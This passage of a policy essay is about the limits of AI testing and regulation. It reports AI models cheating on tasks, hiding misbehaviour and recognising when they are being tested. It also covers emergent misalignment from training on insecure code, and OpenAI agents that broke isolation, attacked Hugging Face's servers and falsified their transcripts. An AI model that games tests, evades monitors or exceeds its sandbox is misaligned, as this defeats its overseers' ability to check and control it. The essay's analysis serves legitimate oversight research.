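| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

It is hard to say which row is right. A model that cheated on a task might have solved it honestly if cheating had been impossible, so counting every such attempt as a failure probably understates its ability. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with software skills it never demonstrated, although its ability to find a hidden answer is also worrying. Leaving them out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which are the ones that determine a long horizon. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

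METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, so its judgement of a finished model relied partly on the kind of extrapolation that a test is meant to replace. The method had worked better on weaker models. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, which is wide but still usable.

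### Did the testers draw out the model's full ability?

A model's score can vary greatly with its instructions, its tools and the time it is allowed. A regulator usually wants to know the most a model could do for a skilled user, so testers try to bring out its best performance, a practice they call elicitation. A model that refuses a dangerous task scores zero on it, whether or not it could have done it. This is presumably why OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that it called "railfree" as well as the final one, along with a guide to setting up the software through which the model runs commands.

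Testers never know whether they have found everything a model can do. Someone may find a better way to use the model a month after release, as happened with step-by-step prompting. Testers cannot fully test for some dangers, because that would mean asking the model to carry out parts of weapons development. In some experiments, models have also done worse in evaluations than in other contexts, which is known as sandbagging. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the model lacks the ability, the testers did not find the right approach, or the model held back.

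### Does the model behave the same way outside the test?

Testers want to know what a model can do and what it tends to do when it could do something harmful. To measure that tendency, a test has to resemble real use closely enough for the model to behave normally. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), which covers the company's safety tests, reports that the model remarked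 that it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated test. That figure is a minimum, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. Later models are probably better at recognising tests. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not give a rate.

A clean test result loses most of its value as evidence if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. Recognition alone does no harm, and many test questions look enough like exam questions that a person would spot them too. To take invented numbers, suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous tendency. If their test would expose that tendency nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If the model usually recognises the test and behaves well in it, so that the test would expose the tendency only one time in ten,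 a clean result lowers the chance only to about 18%. The testers see the same report in both cases, so they cannot tell from it which figure applies.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this, because it suggested that the company would also notice something worse. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. The argument makes sense. If it is right, a developer can't demonstrate safety to a regulator with behavioural tests alone. It would also have to show that its tests would have caught a model that was hiding something.

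### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Even a model that behaves exactly the same in tests and in use can fail too rarely for testers to notice. Suppose it fails in a proportion p of uses, and testers try it n times on cases that they pick at random from real use. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

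(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes n tests without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the limit is about 0.3%, which still allows up to 30,000 failures a day for a product with 10 million daily uses.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a day at 10 million uses |
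|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The last row requires as many tests as the product gets uses in three days, and a person or a program has to judge every answer. The bound is only an upper limit, so the true failure rate could be far lower, or even zero. But even a low rate matters at this scale. If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, a run of 1,000 tests will find no failures about nine times in ten, and the product will fail about 1,000 times a day.

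All this assumes that testers draw their cases from the same mix as real use, which they rarely can before release. Suppose that 2% of real conversations are with someone in a mental health crisis, and that the model gives a dangerous answer in a fifth of those and never anywhere else. Its overall failure rate is 0.4%, or 40,000 failures a day, which is above the supposed ceiling. If the test set contains no such conversations, testers would never see a failure, even after a million runs. Test writers often include especially hard cases, but this helps only with difficulties they have thought of. Bengio and colleagues mention that people have got past safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request. Malicious users look for such gaps, so their requests are nothing like a random sample.

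Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often have to show that a system meets a numerical reliability threshold. Nobody can yet do this for the harmful behaviours of a general-purpose model, partly because nobody can describe in advance how people will use it.

### Models trained to sound warm

Many companies now train models to sound friendly and caring. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what else this training changes. They rewrote chatbots' answers from real conversations in a warmer style, kept the content the same, and retrained five models on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and warm versions questions with known answers about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

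The main finding is that warm models made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals. The average rise on plain questions was smaller, at 7.4 points, but this was still a large relative increase because the originals had error rates of only 4% to 35%. The rise grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to about 11 when the user suggested a wrong answer. Yet the warm models did about as well as the originals on two popular benchmarks of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. When the researchers retrained three of the models to sound cold instead, accuracy stayed roughly the same or improved, so the warmth, rather than the retraining itself, probably caused the extra errors.

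Bengio and colleagues infer from this that some harms surface only after release, which seems a little stronger than the evidence supports. Ibrahim and colleagues found the errors with tests, including some question sets that developers already use widely. A developer would have missed the problem by running only the general-knowledge and mathematics benchmarks, but would have seen part of it by also running the medical questions. It is more worrying that nobody had an obvious reason to rerun medical questions after a change of tone.

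Businesses also often adapt a model for their own product after its developer has finished testing it. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) argue in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, an earlier version of the study, that rules centred on testing before release handle the risks of such changes badly.

### Emergent misalignment

People shade the truth to be kind, so it is understandable that a change of tone can cost a model some accuracy. Other side effects of training have been much harder to anticipate. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained an unexplained security flaw. As they expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80% of the time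 on similar requests. But it also began to answer harmless questions unrelated to code by asserting that AI should enslave humans, giving illegal advice or praising Nazi ideology. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they went against what its developers and users would want, compared with none of the original model's. The share was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while the effect was nearly absent in weaker models.

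In the comparison groups, models retrained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models retrained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it to be insecure, for example for a security class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters more than their content. Retraining on code that harms an unsuspecting user seems to push the model towards a generally malicious character, but this is still a hypothesis.

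They first published the result in February 2025, and many researchers have tested it since. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect with wrong advice on subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and a person checking the training data is more likely to miss it. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four model families tested, including newer ones. Other results are less uniform. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) again found the effect in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23 percentage points, but cites other work that found no such effect in one mid-sized Qwen model. Researchers still mostly have to train a given model on a given set of data to learn whether it will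 react badly.

For testing, the most troubling follow-up is *Conditional misalignment* (2026). It examined models retrained on a mix of the insecure code and ordinary, harmless examples, which a developer might add in the hope of diluting the insecure code. Whatever the proportions, the models looked fine in the standard evaluation, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that the dilution worked. But when the instructions described a coding assistant, which resembles the setting of the bad examples, the misaligned answers returned, and they were more common the more insecure code the training had included. This happened with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

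Inspecting the training data may not help either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers, removed every number with an unpleasant association, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model picked up some of the misalignment, although its training data looked harmless.

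These are laboratory experiments, and no sensible company would deliberately train its model on thousands of examples of sabotaged code. Most of the data sets are also at least partly synthetic. Betley and colleagues discuss only one natural data set, which consists of wrong answers written by people. Training on it caused broad misalignment, but the affected models also tended to become incoherent. However, Betley and colleagues also cite work in which misalignment resulted from training on reward hacking, where a model earns its reward by cheating on a task instead of doing it. Developers reward models automatically on huge numbers of tasks, so they can reward some cheating without intending to.

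### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym on several of its own models. It started tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each use software tools to work through a task. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. METR later established that about 1,200 of them had found a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

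Nobody had told the agents to cooperate. OpenAI thinks the habit began in other training exercises, where it does teach agents to work together, and spread to tasks they were supposed to do alone. Once in contact, the agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task to run experiments that would give the others information. METR thinks that together they reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. A company that tests its agents one at a time would therefore underestimate what a group of them can do.

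METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they had read ExploitGym's published description and reasoned that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained each flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

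Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. The impossible problems seem to have contributed heavily, since 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI also found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had rewarded them. OpenAI says this may have made the model more likely to cheat in July, which fits the laboratory work on reward hacking.

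Here the test was more dangerous than ordinary use, though people usually worry that a model will behave well in tests and badly in use. OpenAI had switched off many of the protections in customers' versions to see what the models could do. It later measured how readily a model compromises computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of ordinary ChatGPT. A model therefore has no single rate of bad behaviour. A rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another, and customers' good experience with a model gives no assurance about how the same model will behave inside a laboratory.

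The incident also damaged the evidence that investigators rely on. METR found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it received, apparently to fool the scorer rather than human readers. All the cases it noticed were small trials, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

Some of the warning signs had been visible for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company missed several and failed to act on them. One team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand how significant this was. Better tests would not have fixed that failure, because the team had already seen the behaviour.

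METR's account also has limits. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had far more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and agreed a list of seven questions with them. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the explanations based on training come only from OpenAI.

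### Looking inside the model

If behaviour in tests is an unreliable guide, researchers can try examining the model directly. Interpretability research tries to explain how a model's internal workings produce its answers. This is difficult because a model contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and any one idea is spread across many of them. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and that existing techniques need major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them badly.

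The techniques have produced some useful results. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified a pattern of internal activity, associated with toxic characters in the training text, whose strength helps to predict whether a retrained model will be misaligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions, before any harmful retraining, and could partly predict from it how the model would score on those questions afterwards. If that worked reliably, a developer could get a warning before retraining a model.

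In testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also used interpretability to suppress internal patterns linked to recognising a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. This gives a rough idea of how much the original results understated the model's tendency to misbehave. But in all these studies the researchers knew which problem they were looking for and had examples of it. Nobody can yet scan a model and certify that it has no dangerous tendencies, and researchers can't search for patterns linked to a problem that nobody has imagined.

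A simpler method currently seems more useful. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can have another model read this "chain of thought" and flag anything worrying. This monitoring works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is going to do. If a developer penalised a model for reasoning that looked bad, the model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and act as before. METR therefore counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company does not train against the chain of thought.

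### What testing has caught

Defenders of testing can point out that most of the problems in this section are known because somebody tested for them. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and published three numbers instead of a single flattering one. Academic researchers found that training a model to be warmer reduces its accuracy, and that training it on insecure code can corrupt its wider behaviour. Tests for biological weapons risks in 2025 led companies to add safeguards. None of these tests proved that a model was safe, but each gave developers something specific to fix or guard against.

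Testers can also turn each failure into a new test. After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and built the evaluation of how readily a model compromises computer systems. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also changing its training so that it rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, which addresses one apparent cause of the incident.

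OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, since the monitors were not running on those evaluations. But OpenAI had also used what it learned from its own investigation to improve the monitors, specifically to detect the kinds of behaviour that occurred in July, so they should do well on this incident. Their performance on an unfamiliar incident would be a better measure, and OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one.

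Outside researchers could check such claims if they had more access than companies normally give them. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier examples. In the Hugging Face case, METR received most of the transcripts but could not run the model that drove the attack, so it could not test whether the model would still look for a way to cheat when given a solvable problem in the same setting.

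## Why AI's effects on society are hard to predict from its abilities

Even if a regulator knew exactly what a new model could do, she could not predict how its release would affect society. The effects depend on whether people adopt the model and change how they work, and then on how competitors and criminals react. Some effects appear only when millions of people rely on the same few systems. Any of these steps can greatly reduce an ability's effect or increase it, and researchers have measured the early steps far better than the late ones.

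### Who uses AI, and for what

Estimates of AI use depend heavily on whom researchers ask. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys from late 2025. About 18% of US firms had adopted AI, while about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI, which produces text or images, for work. Part of the gap arises because large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a US Census Bureau working paper, also reports that 18% of firms use AI, but the figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, adoption is 50–60%. Some employees presumably also use AI without their employer knowing.

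The number of users is a poor measure of how much they rely on AI. In the same survey, 57% of the firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Use varies widely between countries, from over half the population in some to probably below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

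Firms have become better at predicting whether they will use AI, but they apparently find it harder to predict what it will change. TechInformed describes research by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' plans with what they did six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. However, the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

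### A randomised trial in a biology laboratory

The companies that added safeguards in 2025 worried that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Leading models beat experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge, but a person who gets good answers may still fail to do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested how much the answers help in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). From June to August 2025, they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

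Participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind that researchers use to carry genes. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three.

So few people finished that this comparison could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks afterwards, and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered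 the success rate or more than doubled it. Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, and the group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

An attacker might find the work harder than the participants did, because the participants received a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They also did the steps separately and never had to run a whole project. However, an attacker may practise for longer than eight weeks, with a better model and more skill in using it, and so might do better than they did.

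How much a better model would help depends on what held the novices back. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they mainly needed to see how to do the physical work. If so, better written advice will not help much until someone combines it with visual guidance or laboratory automation. But the models also often gave the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and newer models may already make fewer of those mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. By the time they published it in February 2026, six months after the last session, developers had released stronger models.

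### From written code to finished software

Programmers have adopted AI more than almost anyone else. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code in over 30 million contributions by 170,000 developers. They estimated that AI writes 29% of the functions, or small units of code, that US developers produce in Python.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied what happens to the extra code, using data on more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Developers who adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.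 The researchers also found that the number of new apps in four large marketplaces has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not grow in any of the four.

Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to publish. A simplified version of their model shows how strong this effect can be:

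output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the work that AI speeds up, and H is the human work that has to follow it. The exponents match their estimate of how well one kind of work substitutes for the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25), but the equal weights are invented. Output is 1 when A and H are both 1. If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, while H stays at 1, output rises by about 24%. Even if A grew without limit, output would rise by only about 26%.

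This doesn't make 30% a ceiling for real software. If AI tools wrote code that needed less review, or took over some of the reviewing, H would no longer be fixed and output could rise quickly. The study also has no direct measure of software quality and leaves out programs that companies write for internal use. Researchers also disagree about the gain on single tasks. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive, and other studies that found gains of 35–40%.

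### Young workers and remote work

If AI makes each programmer more productive, employers might hire fewer programmers, or they might hire more because software has become cheaper to make. Economists have studied employment records, especially those of people starting their careers, to find out which is happening.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll data on several million US workers and ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations fell by about 11%, while the number in other occupations grew by about 10%. The most exposed occupations therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than if they had grown at the same rate as the others.

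Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses were largest in occupations where people tend to have AI do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it as a helper. Most of this would be expected if AI were replacing beginners.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think that remote work explains the fall in junior hiring better than AI does. When staff work from home, beginners are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, so a firm may prefer to hire someone experienced. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the same ones that are exposed to AI, and rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77. Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the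 US, the UK, Canada and Australia. When they analysed AI exposure and remote work separately, a high level of either went with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they analysed the two together, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect mostly disappeared.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their own data. The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth. The intervals follow from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' published standard errors.

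| Factors taken into account | Gap in employment growth, percentage points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

In these data, remote work accounts for little of the gap and education accounts for about half, but the education result is hard to interpret. AI may be best at replacing knowledge that people learn from textbooks, in which case it would hit graduate jobs hardest and adjusting for education would hide part of AI's effect. If graduates are struggling for an unrelated reason, the adjustment is correct and the remaining gap could be zero.

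The timing is also in dispute. The economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. Employ America notes that only 3.7% of US firms reported using AI in September 2023, when graduates' position in the job market had already been worsening for years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the exposed occupations followed a different path before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, but say the gap had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022 and has widened steadily since.

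European figures are just as mixed. According to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026), the German ifo Institute found that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14% since late 2022. Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on the young across all 27 member states. Young people's hiring rate fell from 17.9% in 2022 to 15.9% in 2025, but the rate for people aged 30 to 49 fell proportionally slightly more, from 10.2% to 8.9%.

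The AI and remote-work explanations could both be partly right, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues count jobs up to June 2026, while Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of new hires up to 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and Lambert and Schindler do not rule out large effects of AI. The cause still matters to governments because the remedies differ. Firms can learn to train beginners remotely, but Lambert and Schindler think more drastic policies would be necessary if AI were mainly responsible.

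### How competitors and attackers respond

In a trial, some people receive a tool while everyone around them carries on as before, but after a public release everyone can respond. Demirer and colleagues cite a study which found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. An author who can write three times as fast gains much less if other authors can too. Responses can also make data less reliable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that generative AI can lead employers to advertise more jobs that they are less serious about filling, which makes job advertisements a worse guide to hiring.

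In computer security, AI can help both attackers and defenders. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence, mostly from AI companies' own security analyses, that criminals and groups associated with states use AI tools in real attacks. Tests such as ExploitGym measure how well a model can attack. Neither kind of evidence is enough to determine which side will gain more, because that also depends on how quickly people repair their systems.

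AI can speed up programming equally for attackers and defenders and still leave defenders worse off, because defenders also have to install their fixes. Suppose someone announces a flaw in a widely used program. Attackers need 30 days to build a working attack, while defenders need 20 days to write a fix and another 15 to install it everywhere, so systems are open to attack for 5 days. Now suppose AI makes both building the attack and writing the fix ten times faster, but installation still takes 15 days because hospitals and factories cannot restart their computers whenever they like. The attack is ready on day 3 and the fix is installed everywhere on day 17, so systems are open to attack for 14 days.

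These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out an advantage for defenders, who can use AI to find and remove flaws in their own code before they release it. This could make software much safer in the long run, but in the meantime attackers can search older software that nobody has checked. Developers are also producing far more code to check. Demirer and colleagues found that agents working alongside a developer raised the number of lines written by 741%, and nobody knows whether those lines contain more or fewer flaws than lines written by humans.

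### Effects that appear only at scale

Suppose that 100 companies each use an AI system that fails on 1% of days. If the systems fail independently, about one company has a failure on an average day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If all 100 companies use the same model and the fault lies in the model, they all fail together on 1% of days. A researcher who studied only one company would measure the same 1% failure rate in both cases.

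A fault in widely used software can disrupt many organisations at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. A fault in a widely used AI model could be harder to detect than a crash, because people may take weeks to notice slightly bad advice. Using models from several developers would reduce the danger, though perhaps by less than it seems, because different models can share weaknesses. For example, training on insecure code has harmed the behaviour of models from several families. One benefit of sharing a model is that its developer can correct a fault for everyone at once.

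Tests of a single AI system will also miss the effects of interactions between agents. In the well-documented attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents made contact with each other and probably achieved things that one agent could not have. Those agents all belonged to one company, which could stop them and read their messages. Once agents from many firms bargain and trade with each other, no single company will have a complete record. Testers also cannot try every combination, since 1,200 agents can form 719,400 different pairs and far more groups of three or more. A precedent is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour as automated traders, which were much simpler programs, reacted to each other's sales. Whether AI agents would be more or less stable than those traders is still debated.

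The slowest effects may be on people's skills. Lambert and Schindler warn that if firms keep hiring fewer beginners, for whatever reason, they will later run short of experienced staff. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, because a beginner it pays to train can take the experience to a competitor. Firms therefore tend to hire fewer beginners than would be best for everyone. Researchers have measured the fall in hiring, but the shortage is a prediction, and it could be wrong if AI helps beginners take on work that used to require experience.

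People could also gradually lose influence over decisions they still formally make. A manager may be right to follow an AI system's recommendations each time, yet after ten years nobody in the firm may be able to tell when the system is wrong. An eight-week trial could not detect this loss, and it would be hard to measure even over ten years because it doesn't happen at any single decision. The coding study found that human review limits output, so firms would be under pressure to review less in order to publish more software, which would remove a check on the AI.

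### Does slow adoption leave time to learn?

Some researchers, including those who describe AI as a "normal technology", expect it to spread slowly enough for society to notice problems and correct them. Data on firms offer some support for this view. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share of US businesses using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, even though models improved a great deal. Most adopters use AI for only a few purposes, and large gains in coding have led to much smaller gains in finished software. Nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no economy-wide loss of jobs.

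Other figures suggest less time. Allen reports that adoption by firms grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, before the Census Bureau changed its method. Individuals have adopted AI at a much higher rate than their employers, and very large firms at a much higher rate than the average firm. A fault in a popular model could therefore already affect many people, even though most firms still don't use AI.

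More time also helps only if people learn something during it. Economists have had millions of payroll records and hundreds of millions of job advertisements, and they still disagree about whether AI has reduced hiring of young people. This is partly because AI spread during the same years as remote work and left no similar group of workers unaffected for comparison. Governments could get clearer answers by arranging comparisons in advance, as Hong and colleagues did, but a trial takes months and its results apply to the models that existed when it began.

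Slow adoption protects least against harms that need few users. A criminal group can use a model in an attack before the average firm has reorganised its work to use one. The agents that broke into Hugging Face mostly ran on a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, so the public had not adopted it.

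## How these unknowns make AI hard to regulate

Slow adoption gives governments time to learn about AI, but they may not be able to act on what they learn. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people could easily change a technology while it is new, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are clear, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology and, in his words, quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, "control has become costly and slow". Researchers call this the Collingridge dilemma.

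Collingridge used the car as one of his cases. In 1905, while a royal commission was examining Britain's motoring laws, a motorists' representative listed dust as the chief cause of bad feeling against cars, according to Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* (1905). Anyone could see the dust, and road builders could prevent it with tar. Exhaust fumes turned out to matter much more, but scientists didn't discover how they form smog until the 1950s, according to Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks*. By then cities had spread out on the assumption that people would drive.

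Collingridge also explained how a technology can become harder to change even when everyone involved behaves sensibly. Electricity planners fear shortages, so they forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations. The plentiful supply encourages people to use more electricity, so demand grows as forecast. This seems to prove the planners right and makes smaller plants or energy saving seem risky. He called this the "hedging circle". The technologies that cost most to correct tend to have long construction times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. AI models mostly lack these features, since developers replace them every few months, but the data centres that run them have all four.

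### Evidence that ages

The evidence dilemma described by Bengio and colleagues resembles Collingridge's dilemma. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data leave people exposed to harm. The two dilemmas differ in how fast the subject changes. The lead in petrol was the same substance in 1975 as in 1925, so each study added to the ones before. But an AI developer may replace a model before a study of it appears. By the time the laboratory trial with novices appeared in February 2026, developers had replaced the mid-2025 models it tested.

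If the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months, then by the end of a one-year study the newest models can handle tasks about 3 times as long as the models studied could. If it doubles every four months, they can handle tasks 8 times as long. In Collingridge's account, a government that waits to regulate gives up some control and gains knowledge, but with AI, some of that knowledge is about models that few people still use.

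While regulators wait, reassuring evidence about AI tends to go out of date faster than worrying evidence. If a model can break into a certain kind of network, its successors probably can too, so that finding stays useful. But a finding that a model can't do something can no longer be relied on as soon as a better model appears.

### What nobody knows and what only developers know

Bengio and colleagues sort the difficulties of managing AI risks into four categories: gaps in scientific understanding, information asymmetries, market failures, and problems of institutional design and coordination. An information asymmetry exists when developers know something important that outsiders don't. Outsiders can find it hard to tell this apart from a gap in scientific understanding, but the two need different remedies. A law can require a company to disclose its test results, but not an explanation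 that nobody has. Both kinds of missing knowledge affect each step of ordinary regulation.

| Step | What nobody knows | What developers may know and regulators may not |
|---|---|---|
| Defining what a rule covers | Which abilities a planned model will have | How much compute and what data the training used |
| Setting a standard | How much a given ability raises the chance of harm | How much risk the company has decided to accept |
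| Checking compliance | Whether a model will behave in use as it did in tests | Results of internal tests, and problems that arose in training |
| Assigning liability | Which design choice led to a particular harm | What staff knew before release |
| Correcting mistakes | Which faults remain undiscovered | How customers actually use the model |

Researchers have found that developers can keep a model from learning some dangerous information, such as about biological threats, by filtering its training data. Outsiders could judge the risk better if they knew what a company had removed, but companies usually say little about their data. They have legitimate reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted material.

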